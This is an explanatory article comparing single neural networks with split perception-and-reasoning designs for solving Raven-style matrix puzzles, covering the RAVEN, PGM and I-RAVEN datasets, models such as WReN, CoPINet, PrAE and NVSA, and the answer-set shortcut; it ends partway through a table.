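# Separating perception from symbolic reasoning in models that solve Raven-style puzzles: effects on interpretability and systematic generalisation

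## Raven-style puzzles and the two claims made for a split design

Raven's Progressive Matrices are a family of nonverbal intelligence tests. Each item shows a pattern or a grid of simple drawings with one piece missing, and the test-taker picks the piece that completes it. John C. Raven, who had studied with the psychologist Charles Spearman, developed the first test in the 1930s to measure what Spearman called eductive ability, the capacity to make meaning out of confusion. Scores on the matrices correlate strongly with scores on other mental tests, which made them attractive to AI researchers as well as psychologists. In *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Yang and Kunda (2023) trace attempts to solve the matrices by computer back to the 1960s.

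Today's models train on tens of thousands of program-generated puzzles in the same format, and they follow one of two designs. In one, a single neural network takes in the pixels and outputs an answer. In the other, one module turns each picture into a list of named attributes, such as the number and colour of its shapes, and a second module works out the rules from those lists. Researchers who favour this split claim that a person can see how the model reached its answer, and that the model does better on puzzles unlike those it trained on. They call such a model "interpretable" and "systematic", but each word covers several properties, and a model can have some of them without the others.

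### A puzzle worked by hand

The puzzles in the AI literature usually have sixteen panels. Eight form a 3x3 matrix with the bottom-right place empty, and the other eight are candidate answers. Only one candidate is correct, so random guessing scores 12.5 percent. In the matrix below, all the shapes have the same size and colour, so the solver only has to work out the number and type of shape. The numbers of shapes come from an example that *Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses to explain its model.

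| First panel | Second panel | Third panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 triangle | 2 squares | 3 circles |
| 1 square | 3 circles | 4 triangles |
| 1 circle | 2 triangles | ? |

The numbers in the top row, 1, 2, 3, fit three possible rules: add one at each step, make the third panel hold as many shapes as the first two together, or use the values 1, 2 and 3 in a different order in each row. The middle row, 1, 3, 4, rules out the first because its steps are two and one, and the third because it contains a 4. It fits the sum rule, since 1 + 3 = 4, so the missing number in the bottom row is 1 + 2 = 3. Each complete row also has one panel of triangles, one of squares and one of circles, and the bottom row still lacks squares. The answer is therefore three squares. A candidate with four squares breaks the rule for number, and one with three circles breaks the rule for type.

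All three readings of the top row, however, predict three shapes in the missing panel. The middle row shows which rule is right but doesn't change the answer, so a solver that ignored it would have answered correctly even with the wrong rule. If the bottom row had begun 2, 3, the wrong rule "add one" would have given four, while the sum would have given five. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence about the solver's reasoning.

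The human test has the same ambiguity. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, describe an arrow that points to twelve, four and eight o'clock along a row. One can describe this as a steady 120-degree rotation or as three separate directions distributed across the row.

### The RAVEN dataset

Chi Zhang and colleagues built RAVEN (Relational and Analogical Visual rEasoNing) in 2019. Researchers have tested almost every learning model for these puzzles on RAVEN, the slightly older dataset PGM, or both. RAVEN has 70,000 puzzles, 10,000 for each of seven panel layouts, called configurations. Three layouts have a single part: one central shape, a 2x2 grid or a 3x3 grid. The other four combine two parts: left and right, top and bottom, a shape inside a larger shape, and a 2x2 grid inside a larger shape. Zhang and colleagues report that people average 84 percent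 on RAVEN, ranging from about 80 percent on the 3x3 grid to 95 percent on the single central shape.

Yang and Kunda worked out the details from the source code of the program that generates the puzzles. Rules act on the number, position, type, size and colour of the shapes. There are five types (from triangle to circle), six sizes and ten colours, and a panel holds up to nine shapes. The shapes also vary in orientation, and in whether those within a panel match one another, but these variations are only distractions. All rules run along the rows. Number and position share a single rule, since separate rules for the two would probably conflict, so a solver has to find four rules, one for number or position and one each for type, size and colour. In a layout with two parts, each part has its own independent set of rules.

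The rules belong to four families. In *Learning Algebraic Representation for Systematic Generalization in Abstract Reasoning*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2021) further sort these into unary, binary and ternary rules, and use this grouping to decide which rules to withhold from training.

| Rule family | What it requires | Example | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | The value stays the same along a row | 2, 2, 2 | Unary |
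| Progression | The value changes by the same step each time | 1, 2, 3 | Unary |
| Arithmetic | The third value is the sum or difference of the first two | 1, 3, 4 | Binary |
| Distribute three | Every row contains the same three values, in varying order | triangle, square, circle | Ternary |

The families are based on five rule types that Carpenter and colleagues found in Raven's problems. One was the addition or subtraction of figures, in which the drawings in two panels combine to make the drawing in the third. RAVEN applies that idea to positions and adds ordinary arithmetic on quantities. It also treats "distribution of two values" as a case of distribute three by counting an absent value as the third.

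### One network or two modules

A single network, which many papers call monolithic, learns to map sixteen images to a choice among eight. Training adjusts all its weights to make correct choices more likely, and its designers do not specify where in the network perception ends and reasoning begins.

In a split design, the frontend is a neural network that converts each panel separately into a scene description, usually a probability for every value of every attribute. For example, it might assign a probability of 0.95 to a panel having two shapes and 0.04 to it having three. The backend receives only these descriptions, not the pixels. It computes a description of the missing panel, *ŝ* = *h*(*g*(*x*₁), …, *g*(*x*₈)), where *g* is the frontend, *h* is the backend and *x*₁ to *x*₈ are the visible panels. The model then chooses the candidate *c* whose description *g*(*c*) is closest to *ŝ*.

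The backend has two jobs. It first finds the rules, either by abduction, which means choosing from a given list those that best explain the visible panels, or by rule induction, which means constructing a rule that nobody supplied beforehand. It then applies the rules to the last row, as with 1 + 2 = 3 above, a step called execution.

Carpenter and colleagues built the reasoning half on its own in 1990. They recorded the eye movements and spoken comments of twelve students working on 34 problems and found that they worked in small steps, comparing neighbouring panels and settling one rule before going back for the next. Two simulations reproduced this. FAIRAVEN performed like the median student in the sample. BETTERAVEN could find more abstract relations and keep track of more goals at once, and it performed like one of the best students. FAIRAVEN compares the panels of a row in pairs and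 matches the pattern of differences to a stored rule. It then generalises the rule over the second row and generates the missing panel before searching the candidates for it.

FAIRAVEN does not take images as input. Instead, the researchers asked a separate group of people to describe each panel, then coded those descriptions by hand for the program. They justified leaving out perception by arguing that it could not explain much of the difference between people, since the students had no difficulty perceiving the shapes and scores on the matrices correlate highly with scores on nonvisual tests. This defence is reasonable for a theory of individual differences, but less help to anyone who wants a machine to solve the puzzle from the image.

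The perceptual half of the design came from visual question answering, in which a system answers a written question about an image. Kexin Yi and colleagues trained a vision system to describe the scene and a language system to translate the question into a program, then ran the program on the description. Jiayuan Mao and colleagues made the symbolic operations differentiable so that the whole system could learn from answers alone. This approach is called neuro-symbolic, and Zhang, Jia and colleagues applied it to RAVEN with their PrAE model.

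### Why a split might generalise better

The case for symbols is older than any of these systems. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against the idea that the mind, at the level psychology describes, is a network of simple units with adjustable connections. Their best-known argument starts from the observation that no native speaker of English knows how to say that John loves the girl but not how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised a phrase book might know only one of these sentences, because each entry can be learned separately. Native speakers know both because they understand how sentences are built from parts. Anyone who knows that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and that a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, can form both sentences.

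They argue that thought shows the same pattern, which they call systematicity. People who can think one of the two thoughts can think the other, so the two mental representations must consist of the same parts in different arrangements. They expect this of animals too. In an example close to a matrix puzzle, they say it would be odd to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger than the square.

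Suppose that a network has one unit for "John as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one loved". The network's design relates these units no more closely to each other than to a unit for "has a handle". Training might still produce both capacities, but nothing in the architecture explains why a network with one should also have the other. The objection is more about explanation than performance. Fodor and Pylyshyn even grant that a classical symbol processor can be built out of network units, but they say that connectionism then describes how the processor is implemented, while the psychological explanation is still in terms of symbols.

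Connectionists replied with networks that encode structure without a separate stored symbol for each part. Paul Smolensky multiplied a vector for a role (the one who loves) by a vector for whatever fills it (John), and added up the products to represent a whole sentence. David Chalmers trained a network to turn encoded active sentences into passive ones without first decoding them. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists work by both among the proposed answers, but says it has generally been unclear whether these models meet the challenge. *Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma they face: a network that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is no alternative to the classical theory.

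The implementation horn is not much of a problem for someone building a puzzle solver, because a network that learned to manipulate symbols internally would still be welcome. The argument also supports only part of a split design. It supports using representations with parts that recombine, but not a boundary between perception and reasoning or hand-written rules. Whether those help has to be tested by experiment.

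The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew the more practical conclusion that AI needs hybrids of neural networks and symbol manipulation. Zhang, Xie and colleagues illustrate the ability he has in mind with letters. A person shown "c, b, a" and "d, c, b" completes "e, d, ?" at once, and can do the same with any other run of consecutive letters. In 2020 Marcus listed rich prior knowledge and sophisticated reasoning techniques as further requirements. Prior knowledge makes results on RAVEN harder to interpret, because a backend often comes with the names of the attributes and a list of the possible rules, while a single network has neither. If the split design scores higher, the cause may be the separation of perception from reasoning, the supplied knowledge, or both.

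### What "interpretable" and "systematic" can mean

In the weakest sense, a model is "interpretable" if a person can read its intermediate steps. For the puzzle above, a split design can print the counts it detected in each panel and the rules it inferred (arithmetic for number, distribute three for type). These variables are built into the design, and printing them helps researchers tell whether a failure came from perception or reasoning. With a single network, researchers must search for such variables after training and may not find them.

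A stronger sense requires grounding, which means that the symbols refer to the properties they name, and readable steps do not guarantee this. If a frontend consistently reports "large" for small shapes and "small" for large ones, a row of constant size still looks constant, and three sizes that recur in every row still look like three recurring sizes. The backend therefore finds the right rule, and the model picks the right answer because the frontend mislabels the candidates in the same way. Some errors do break a rule. A frontend that counted one shape too many would turn 1, 3, 4 into 2, 4, 5, and the third number would no longer be the sum of the first two. In practice, a model can find the correct rule more reliably than it identifies the attribute. When Zhang and colleagues trained PrAE on 2x2 grids and tested it on single central shapes, its frontend identified the size correctly 68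 percent of the time, while its backend found the correct rule for size 99 percent of the time.

The most demanding sense of interpretability concerns interventions. If someone changes an intermediate value, the answer should change as the explanation predicts. For example, if someone raises the second count in the bottom row from 2 to 3 and keeps the sum rule, the model should now look for four shapes. A backend that reads only the scene description has to pass this test for edits to that description, because it has no other input. The frontend has no such guarantee. Drawing one more shape into the panel should change the reported number and leave the reported colour alone, but a learned network may change both.

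The term "systematic generalisation" needs similar care. In the mildest case, a model meets new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model trained on pairs of triangles and trios of squares might be tested on three triangles, or a model trained on one layout might be tested on another. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of John and the girl is also of this kind, because every word is known and only the arrangement is new.

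Puzzles with new attribute values, such as a darker grey or more shapes than any training panel contained, depart further from the training data. The frontend may fail on these before any reasoning starts, because a module with ten outputs for colour cannot represent an eleventh. Zhang, Xie and colleagues list the fixed and known set of values for each attribute among their system's limitations.

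In the algebraic paper, Zhang and colleagues test generalisation to new rules under three conditions on 3x3 grids. In the systematicity condition, a term they use more narrowly than Fodor and Pylyshyn do, the training puzzles contain some rules from each group and the test puzzles contain the rest. In the productivity condition, the model trains only on unary rules and is tested only on binary ones, on the reasoning that addition amounts to repeated steps of a progression. The localism condition swaps the two sets. However, withholding a rule from the training puzzles is not enough to test whether a model can handle new rules. The programmer may have already put subtraction on the backend's list, even if no training puzzle uses it. A correct answer to a subtraction puzzle then shows that the model can select the rule, which is a smaller achievement than constructing it.

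## How single networks solve the puzzles, and where they fail

*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM) dataset, a year before RAVEN, to test how networks handle material deliberately left out of their training. It also introduced a single network, the Wild Relation Network (WReN), which many later papers extend or use for comparison.

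### The Wild Relation Network

WReN scores the candidates one at a time. It places a candidate in the empty corner and processes the nine panels in four steps:

1. A small convolutional network, the usual kind for images, converts each panel separately into a vector. A tag attached to the vector records the panel's place in the matrix.
2. A second network, *p*, takes these vectors two at a time and outputs a new vector for each pair. Nine panels give 81 ordered pairs, counting each panel paired with itself.
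3. The model adds up the 81 pair vectors.
4. A third network, *q*, turns the sum into one number, the candidate's score.

In symbols, the score of candidate *k* is

*s*ₖ = *q*( Σ *p*(*y*, *z*) ),

where *y* and *z* each run over the vectors of the eight visible panels and the candidate. After doing this for all eight candidates, the model converts the scores into probabilities and picks the highest.

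WReN therefore encodes each panel separately before comparing panels, as a split design does. Unlike a frontend, however, it passes on a list of numbers with no assigned meanings. Its rules are just as hard to locate, because no part of the network outputs "arithmetic" or "number". The sum rule in the row 1, 3, 4 involves all three panels, but *p* receives only two at a time, so *q* has to recover the rule from the sum of *p*'s 81 outputs.

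When Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) removed the position tags in *Learning Perceptual Inference by Contrasting*, WReN's accuracy on PGM fell from 62.5 to 39.3 percent. They concluded that WReN takes a shortcut by memorising positions, but this seems too harsh. A sum is the same in any order, so without tags the network cannot identify which three panels form a row, and any solver lacking that information would do worse.

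WReN correctly answered 62.6 percent of puzzles of the same kind as those it was trained on. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, got 42.0 percent when given all sixteen panels together. A ResNet that scored the candidates one at a time, as WReN does, got 48.0 percent, so most of WReN's lead probably comes from comparing panels in pairs. Barrett and colleagues also trained a ResNet on the eight candidates without the matrix, and it got 22.4 percent, compared with the 12.5 percent expected from guessing.

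### PGM and its eight regimes

A program generates each PGM puzzle from one to four triples. Each triple consists of a relation, a kind of object and an attribute, so [progression, shape, colour] means the shade of the shapes increases along the rows or columns. The objects are shapes or background lines, and the attributes are the same five as in RAVEN. The relations are progression, consistent union (PGM's name for distribute three) and the logical operations AND, OR and XOR. Under XOR, the third panel contains whatever appears in exactly one of the other two. Only 29 triples are possible, because some combinations do not make sense.

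Attributes without a rule usually vary at random, as a distraction. When Barrett and colleagues held them constant, WReN's accuracy rose from 62.6 to 78.3 percent. The survey *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) reports an average of 1.37 rules per puzzle in PGM and 6.29 in RAVEN. But PGM has far more puzzles than RAVEN, with 1.42 million in each version of the dataset.

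The program chooses the triples before drawing the puzzles, so researchers can control exactly what the training puzzles lack. PGM comes in eight versions, called regimes. The validation puzzles in each regime follow the same restrictions as the training puzzles. The test puzzles break those restrictions in every regime except the neutral one. The table gives accuracy in percent. The rule-label column shows WReN's accuracy after extra training to name the rules, and the last column shows the best test score for any network in Małkiński and Mańdziuk's survey.

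| Regime | What is new in the test puzzles | WReN, validation | WReN, test | WReN with rule labels, test | Best network by 2022, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Only the particular images | 63.0 | 62.6 | 76.9 | 98.0 |
| Interpolation | Colours or sizes between those used in training | 79.0 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 84.6 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | Rules on two attributes that never had rules in the same training puzzle | 46.7 | 27.2 | 51.7 | 79.6 |
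| Held-out triple pairs | Two familiar triples that never occurred together | 63.9 | 41.9 | 56.3 | 76.6 |
| Held-out triples | A familiar relation on an object and attribute it never governed | 63.4 | 19.0 | 20.1 | 30.8 |
| Held-out line type | Any rule on the type of line | 59.5 | 14.4 | 16.4 | 30.1 |
| Held-out shape colour | Any rule on the colour of shapes | 59.1 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 16.9 |
| Extrapolation | Colours or sizes from the upper half of the range, after training on the lower half | 69.3 | 17.2 | 15.5 | 24.9 |

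Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing test scores between regimes, because some test sets may be harder than others. The drop from validation score to test score within a row is a better guide. WReN's score dropped 22 points when the test puzzles combined familiar triples in new pairs, but it was still more than three times chance, so WReN had not just memorised each combination as a separate kind of puzzle.

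WReN lost 44 points on new triples. This regime is closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of John and the girl, because only the pairing of relation and attribute is new. A network that represented XOR separately from the things XOR applies to should have handled these puzzles. Barrett and colleagues say that a person who can apply XOR to the colour of lines would almost certainly manage it with the colour of shapes, but that people have limits too and might be unsure what XOR means for size. When training contained no rules on line type or shape colour, WReN scored 14.4 and 12.5 percent, exactly the same as the ResNet that was not shown the matrix.

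Extrapolation caused the largest fall, 52 points. Because these puzzles have the same abstract structure as the interpolation ones, Barrett and colleagues suspect that the network may not properly perceive shades and sizes outside those it was trained on. Perception may also explain WReN's results on single-rule puzzles in the neutral regime, where it scored 80.1 percent when the rule concerned the number of shapes and 26.4 percent when it concerned their size. Either the network fails to tell similar sizes apart or it fails to reason about them, but WReN does not output its estimates of size, so nobody can check which.

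### Training the network to name the rules

Barrett and colleagues then tested whether a network learns better when it has to explain its answers. They gave WReN a second task, predicting a label of twelve yes-or-no entries, one for each kind of object, attribute and relation. The training loss became *L* = *L*(answer) + β *L*(label), with β = 10.

The labels helped WReN recombine what it had learned. Accuracy rose from 62.6 to 76.9 percent in the neutral regime, from 41.9 to 56.3 percent on new pairs of triples, and from 27.2 to 51.7 percent on new pairs of attributes. The labels barely helped with new triples. In the extrapolation regime, validation accuracy on the familiar range of colours and sizes rose from 69.3 to 93.6 percent, but test accuracy on the other half of the range fell from 17.2 to 15.5 percent.

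The labels are harder to judge as explanations. WReN answered 87.4 percent of puzzles correctly when its label was right and 34.8 percent when it was wrong. The relation mattered most. Accuracy was 86.8 percent with the relations right and 32.1 percent with them wrong, but only 16 points lower with the kind of object wrong than with it right. The first two figures and the overall accuracy of 76.9 percent imply that the label was right for about 80 percent of puzzles, that about 9 percent of the correct answers came with a wrong label, and that about 44 percent of the wrong answers came with a right one.

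A wrong label is therefore a good sign that the answer is wrong too, but a right label does less to show that the answer is correct than it seems to. In practice, users would not know which labels were wrong, but they could use the network's certainty as a guide. The answer was correct more often when the twelve predictions were further from 0.5 on average.

The label also loses information because Barrett and colleagues merged all of a puzzle's triples into one list, which doesn't record which elements came from the same triple. For example, a puzzle with a progression in the type of its shapes and XOR on the colour of its lines has the same label as one with a progression in the colour of its shapes and XOR on the type of its lines. A person reading the label could tell which relations, objects and attributes the rules involve, but not how they combine.

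A more basic problem is that WReN's answer does not depend on its label. The network outputs the two in parallel, so editing the label by hand would not change the answer. As Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe the method, the network predicts the label from the sum of its representations of all eight completed matrices, seven of which contain a wrong answer. The label is therefore the same whichever candidate the network chooses. In a split design, by contrast, the inferred rule produces the answer. WReN's label at best describes the puzzle correctly, and its strong association with accuracy may partly reflect that some puzzles are easy both to label and to answer.

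The benefit seen on PGM also did not always carry over to RAVEN, where several groups found that training with rule labels lowered accuracy. Małkiński and Mańdziuk report that they overcame this in earlier work by encoding the labels in a way that gives a more accurate training signal. The merged list was probably a poor signal for RAVEN in particular because every RAVEN puzzle has rules on nearly all the attributes, so the list hardly differs from one puzzle to the next.

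### The answer-set shortcut in RAVEN

Meanwhile, single networks appeared to have overtaken people on RAVEN. In the paper that examined WReN's tags, Zhang and colleagues also introduced their own network, CoPINet, which scored 91.4 percent against a human average of 84.4. CoPINet processes all eight candidates together. Its main component, the contrast module, computes what the eight completed matrices have in common and subtracts it from each, leaving what is distinctive. The idea came from psychological research in which people learned concepts better by comparing contrasting cases.

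Hu, Ma and colleagues (2020) found in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* that the correct answer to a RAVEN puzzle can be identified from the candidate answers alone, because RAVEN's program makes each wrong candidate by changing one attribute of the correct answer. The middle column below shows candidates made this way for the puzzle worked by hand earlier, whose answer was three squares. The example assumes that the shapes are grey.

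| Candidate | RAVEN's method | I-RAVEN's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 grey squares | 3 grey squares |
| 2 | 4 grey squares | 4 grey squares |
| 3 | 2 grey squares | 3 grey circles |
| 4 | 3 grey circles | 4 grey circles |
| 5 | 3 grey triangles | 3 black squares |
| 6 | 3 grey pentagons | 4 black squares |
| 7 | 3 black squares | 3 black circles |
| 8 | 3 white squares | 4 black circles |

Six of the eight RAVEN-style candidate answers have three shapes, six are grey and five contain squares. A solver can find the correct answer, three grey squares, by combining the most common values without looking at the matrix.

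To test whether networks exploit this, Hu and colleagues trained two of them on the candidate answers alone. CoPINet scored 94.2 percent without the matrix, slightly more than with it. A ResNet scored 71.9 percent without the matrix and 53.4 percent with it.

Their repaired dataset, I-RAVEN (Impartial-RAVEN), keeps RAVEN's matrices but replaces the candidates. The program picks three attributes and one alternative value for each. Starting from the correct answer, it adds a copy with the first attribute changed, then copies of both with the second changed, then copies of all four with the third changed. Every combination of the original and alternative values appears once, as in the right-hand column of the table, and each value occurs in four candidates, so no candidate stands out. Without the matrix, CoPINet fell to 14.2 percent and the ResNet to 12.2. With it, CoPINet scored 46.1 percent,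 about half of its result on RAVEN.

CoPINet could have scored 46.1 percent on I-RAVEN by partly understanding most puzzles, rather than fully understanding nearly half. Correctly predicting any one of the three attributes that distinguish the candidates halves the number of possible answers, so a solver that always got two right and guessed the third would score 50 percent.

The shortcut also suggests a different reading of an earlier experiment. When Zhang and colleagues removed the contrast module from a simplified CoPINet, accuracy on RAVEN fell from 86.2 to 20.8 percent. They took this as evidence that contrast is crucial to reasoning, in machines as in people. On PGM, the same change lowered accuracy by only 9 points. The module computes what the candidates share, so it is well suited to finding their most common values. The shortcut is therefore a likelier explanation for most of the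 effect on RAVEN, although the two datasets differ in other ways. CoPINet's apparent efficiency is also doubtful, because it reached 86.4 percent with only half of the training puzzles on a dataset that could be solved from the candidates alone.

Hu and colleagues' own model, SRAN, did not depend on the flaw. It extracts a representation of the rule from the first two rows and selects the candidate that makes the third row match it. It scored 60.7 percent on RAVEN and 60.8 percent on I-RAVEN.

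Another way to rule out the shortcut is to hide the candidates. Pekar, Benny and Wolf (2020), in *Generating Correct Answers for Progressive Matrices Intelligence Tests*, trained a network that draws the missing panel from the eight visible ones. They used the candidates in training, but the part of the network that draws the panel never receives them. To score the drawings, they placed each one among the seven wrong candidates from its PGM puzzle and had an existing solver choose. MRNet, a strong solver, picked the drawing 65.4 percent of the time. It picked the true answer 93.3 percent of the time, but only about 77 to 81 percent when the same image generator had redrawn that answer, so poor image quality accounts for a good part of the gap. In a separate study with 22 people, 70.1 percent of the drawings had the right value for the attribute governed by the rule, compared with 6.4 percent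 of randomly chosen candidates.

A single network can evidently work out much of the answer from the matrix. The drawing also lets a person inspect what the network predicted would fill the empty place, which WReN never shows, but the drawing doesn't make the rule explicit.

### How far single networks had come by 2022

Better designs soon closed most of the gap on familiar puzzles. In Małkiński and Mańdziuk's survey, the best network on I-RAVEN was the Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL), which scored 95.0 percent, or 96.8 with an improved training method. Both figures are well above the human average measured on RAVEN. SCL has about 137,000 adjustable weights, compared with WReN's 1.2 million. It splits its internal vectors into groups and applies the same small network to each group. This resembles a backend that handles number, type, size and colour in turn, but SCL's designers don't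 specify what each group should represent. High accuracy on I-RAVEN therefore doesn't require a declared boundary between perception and reasoning, or named attributes, so a split design needs some other advantage to be worth using.

Such an advantage could show in the PGM regimes. MLRN, an extension of WReN, solved 98.0 percent of neutral puzzles, but only 57.8 percent in the interpolation regime, which is below WReN's score, and 14.9 percent in extrapolation. The best extrapolation score in the survey, 24.9 percent, came from NCD, which trains without the correct answers and solved only 47.6 percent of neutral puzzles. Accuracy on familiar puzzles was thus a poor guide to accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Only nine of the 32 methods with PGM results had scores for all eight regimes, which Małkiński and Mańdziuk put down partly to the size of the dataset.

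Models had become much better at handling new combinations of familiar triples, partly because of rule labels, which raised SCL's accuracy on new attribute pairs from 40.8 to 79.6 percent. Triples that never occurred in training remained hard, with a best score of 30.8 percent, also from SCL with labels.

### Leaving whole rules out of training

None of PGM's regimes is designed to remove a relation completely, so a network tested on a new triple involving XOR has normally been trained on XOR with other attributes. Li (2025), in *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, removed entire rule families from I-RAVEN. One training set contained no puzzles in which any attribute followed a progression, and the other contained none with either progression or arithmetic. Li then tested each model separately on puzzles with the familiar rules and puzzles with the omitted ones.

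Two of the three models, CoPINet and the Dual-Contrast Network (DCNet), work from pixels. DCNet compares the completed third row with the two rows above and contrasts the candidate answers with one another. The third model, which Li trained from scratch, is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It receives a text list rather than images. The list gives the true type, size, colour and other properties of the shapes in each panel, and the model writes the same kind of list for the missing panel.

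| Model | Progression omitted: familiar rules | Progression omitted: omitted rule | Progression and arithmetic omitted: familiar rules | Progression and arithmetic omitted: omitted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPINet | 58.5 | 30.3 | 72.8 | 16.1 |
| DCNet | 56.9 | 36.4 | 77.4 | 23.9 |
| Transformer on attribute text | 92.6 | 47.0 | 93.4 | 31.5 |

Every model did far worse on rules omitted from training. With two families missing, CoPINet scored close to chance. The two pixel-based networks did better on familiar rules when training covered fewer rules, which Li attributes to the smaller variety of combinations left to learn. A network can score above chance on omitted rules without working out the missing rule, because if other attributes in the puzzle follow familiar rules, each one it gets right narrows the choice of answers. The study leaves out SCL, the strongest single network on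 I-RAVEN in the 2022 survey, so its results are better evidence about two particular designs than about single networks in general.

The transformer is the most informative of the three models about whether to separate perception from reasoning, because it starts from a perfect scene description. On familiar rules it beat the pixel-based networks by 16 to 36 points. Better input is one plausible reason, although the models differ in many other ways. Correct panel descriptions did not make up for a lack of training on the omitted rules, where accuracy fell to about half with progression missing and to a third with arithmetic missing too. The transformer's mistakes were often small, but one wrong value can be enough to point to a different candidate. On puzzles with a single central shape and progression omitted, it wrote 96.9 percent of the individual values correctly but chose the right candidate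 only 45.3 percent of the time.

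## Turning pixels into a description of the scene

Li's transformer received a correct list of every panel's attributes, but a split design has to produce that list from the image. Some frontends process a panel one region at a time, while others process the whole panel at once.

### One panel through PrAE's frontend

PrAE, the Probabilistic Abduction and Execution model of Zhang and colleagues, works region by region. Take a panel from the 2x2 grid layout with two squares in the upper half and nothing in the lower half. The frontend processes it in three steps:

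1. A window slides over the panel and cuts out the regions where a shape could be, in this case four.
2. A small convolutional network examines each region separately. It has four branches, which estimate whether the region contains a shape at all and, if so, its type, size and colour.
3. A fixed calculation combines the estimates for the four regions into five probability distributions for the whole panel, covering number, position, type, size and colour.

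No branch estimates number or position. The position follows from which regions contain a shape, and the number from how many do. For a panel with *N* regions, the formula for the number is

P(Number = *k*) = Σ P(*r*₁ = *R*₁) × … × P(*r*ₙ = *R*ₙ), with *n* = *N*.

Here *rⱼ* is 1 if region *j* contains a shape and 0 if it doesn't, and *R*₁ to *R*ₙ describe one possible arrangement of full and empty regions. The product is the probability of that arrangement, and the sum runs over all arrangements with exactly *k* shapes.

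Suppose the network gives each of the two upper regions a 0.9 probability of containing a shape and each of the two lower ones 0.1. Six arrangements have two shapes. The correct one, with both shapes above, has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561. Four others have one shape above and one below, at 0.0081 each, and the last has both shapes below, at 0.0001. These six probabilities add up to P(2), which is about 0.689. RAVEN has no empty panels, so the frontend drops the case of zero shapes and rescales the rest to add up to one.

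| Number of shapes | Arrangements | Probability | After dropping the empty panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.008 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 0.148 | 0.149 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.689 | 0.694 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.148 | 0.149 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The network assigns a 90 percent probability to its prediction for each region, but the frontend assigns only 69 percent to the count. In a 3x3 grid, 90 percent probabilities for each of the nine regions would give a 39 percent chance that all nine predictions were right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty accumulates this way in panels with many shapes. The formula also treats errors in different regions as independent. A network that tends to miss small shapes may miss several in the same panel, which would make the calculated probabilities wrong.

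### Why the frontend passes on probabilities

The frontend could report only "two shapes" and omit the rest of the table. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the probabilities. The first is that the backend can then tolerate mistakes. Suppose that, for the row 1, 3, 4 from the puzzle worked by hand, the frontend gives the middle panel a probability of 0.5 for two shapes and 0.45 for three. With hard labels, the row becomes 1, 2, 4, which is neither a progression nor a sum. If the backend receives the probabilities instead, this row still gives the sum rule some support, and clearer evidence from another row can decide which rule applies.

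The other reason for using probabilities is that they help the frontend learn. A network learns by measuring how a tiny change in each weight would change its error. Such a change almost never turns the label "two" into "three", so hard labels would give the frontend nothing to learn from when the model picks the wrong answer. Probabilities change smoothly, so the error can pass back through the backend to the frontend's weights. Researchers can therefore train a frontend on whole puzzles, using the correct answers and rule labels, without labelling the shapes in every panel.

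### What a fixed list of attributes shows and leaves out

For a 2x2 grid, the scene description consists of 40 probabilities, few enough for a person to read in full: four for number, fifteen for position, five for type, six for size and ten for colour.

This openness exposed a fault in RAVEN that, with a single network, would have shown up only as a lower score. In *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022) built NVSA, a model whose frontend produces the same five distributions. By inspecting its output, they found that some small squares in the layout with a grid inside a larger shape look identical even though their size labels differ by one step, because the image resolution is too low to show the difference. The fault affected 42 percent of panels, and they merged the indistinguishable sizes before measuring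 the frontend's accuracy.

A shared list also makes the parts interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues built ALANS, the model in their algebraic paper, by attaching a different backend to PrAE's frontend.

However, the list limits what the model can express. Zhang and colleagues note that PrAE cannot reason from lines and corners. Its smallest unit is a whole shape, so it cannot describe half a drawing, as Raven's problems on the addition of figures require.

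Separate distributions also lose information about which attribute values occur together. If a blurry panel could show either one large shape or two small ones, the description records the uncertainty about number and size, but not that "large" goes with "one".

None of PrAE's branches outputs orientation, which is one of RAVEN's distractions, so its backend never receives it. A single network has to learn from the training puzzles that orientation doesn't matter. Some of a split design's advantage on RAVEN may therefore come from people removing a distraction by hand.

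### Keeping each colour with its shape

PrAE's window usually contains one shape, so the network can hardly attach one shape's colour to another, but a network that takes in the whole panel at once can make this mistake. For example, if a network has four units that stand for red, blue, square and triangle, a red square next to a blue triangle activates all four, and so does a blue square next to a red triangle. Researchers call this the binding problem or the "superposition catastrophe", which *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (2025) defines as confusing which attribute belongs to which object.

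Earlier neuro-symbolic systems for visual question answering used one network to find the objects and another to describe them. NVSA uses a single network and keeps the objects distinct by representing the scene with a vector-symbolic architecture, a method of building structured descriptions out of long random vectors. According to Hersche and colleagues, the two-network approach takes about six times as many trainable weights as NVSA's network.

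Each attribute value gets its own vector of 512 entries, randomly set to +1 or −1. Two such vectors are almost certain to be nearly unrelated, meaning that their cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to +1, is close to zero. NVSA describes an object by multiplying the vectors of its attributes entry by entry (binding). It describes a scene by adding the vectors of the objects (bundling) and rounding each entry of the sum to +1 or −1. The table shows this arithmetic without the rounding, using four-entry vectors chosen to make the example work.

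| Item | Vector |
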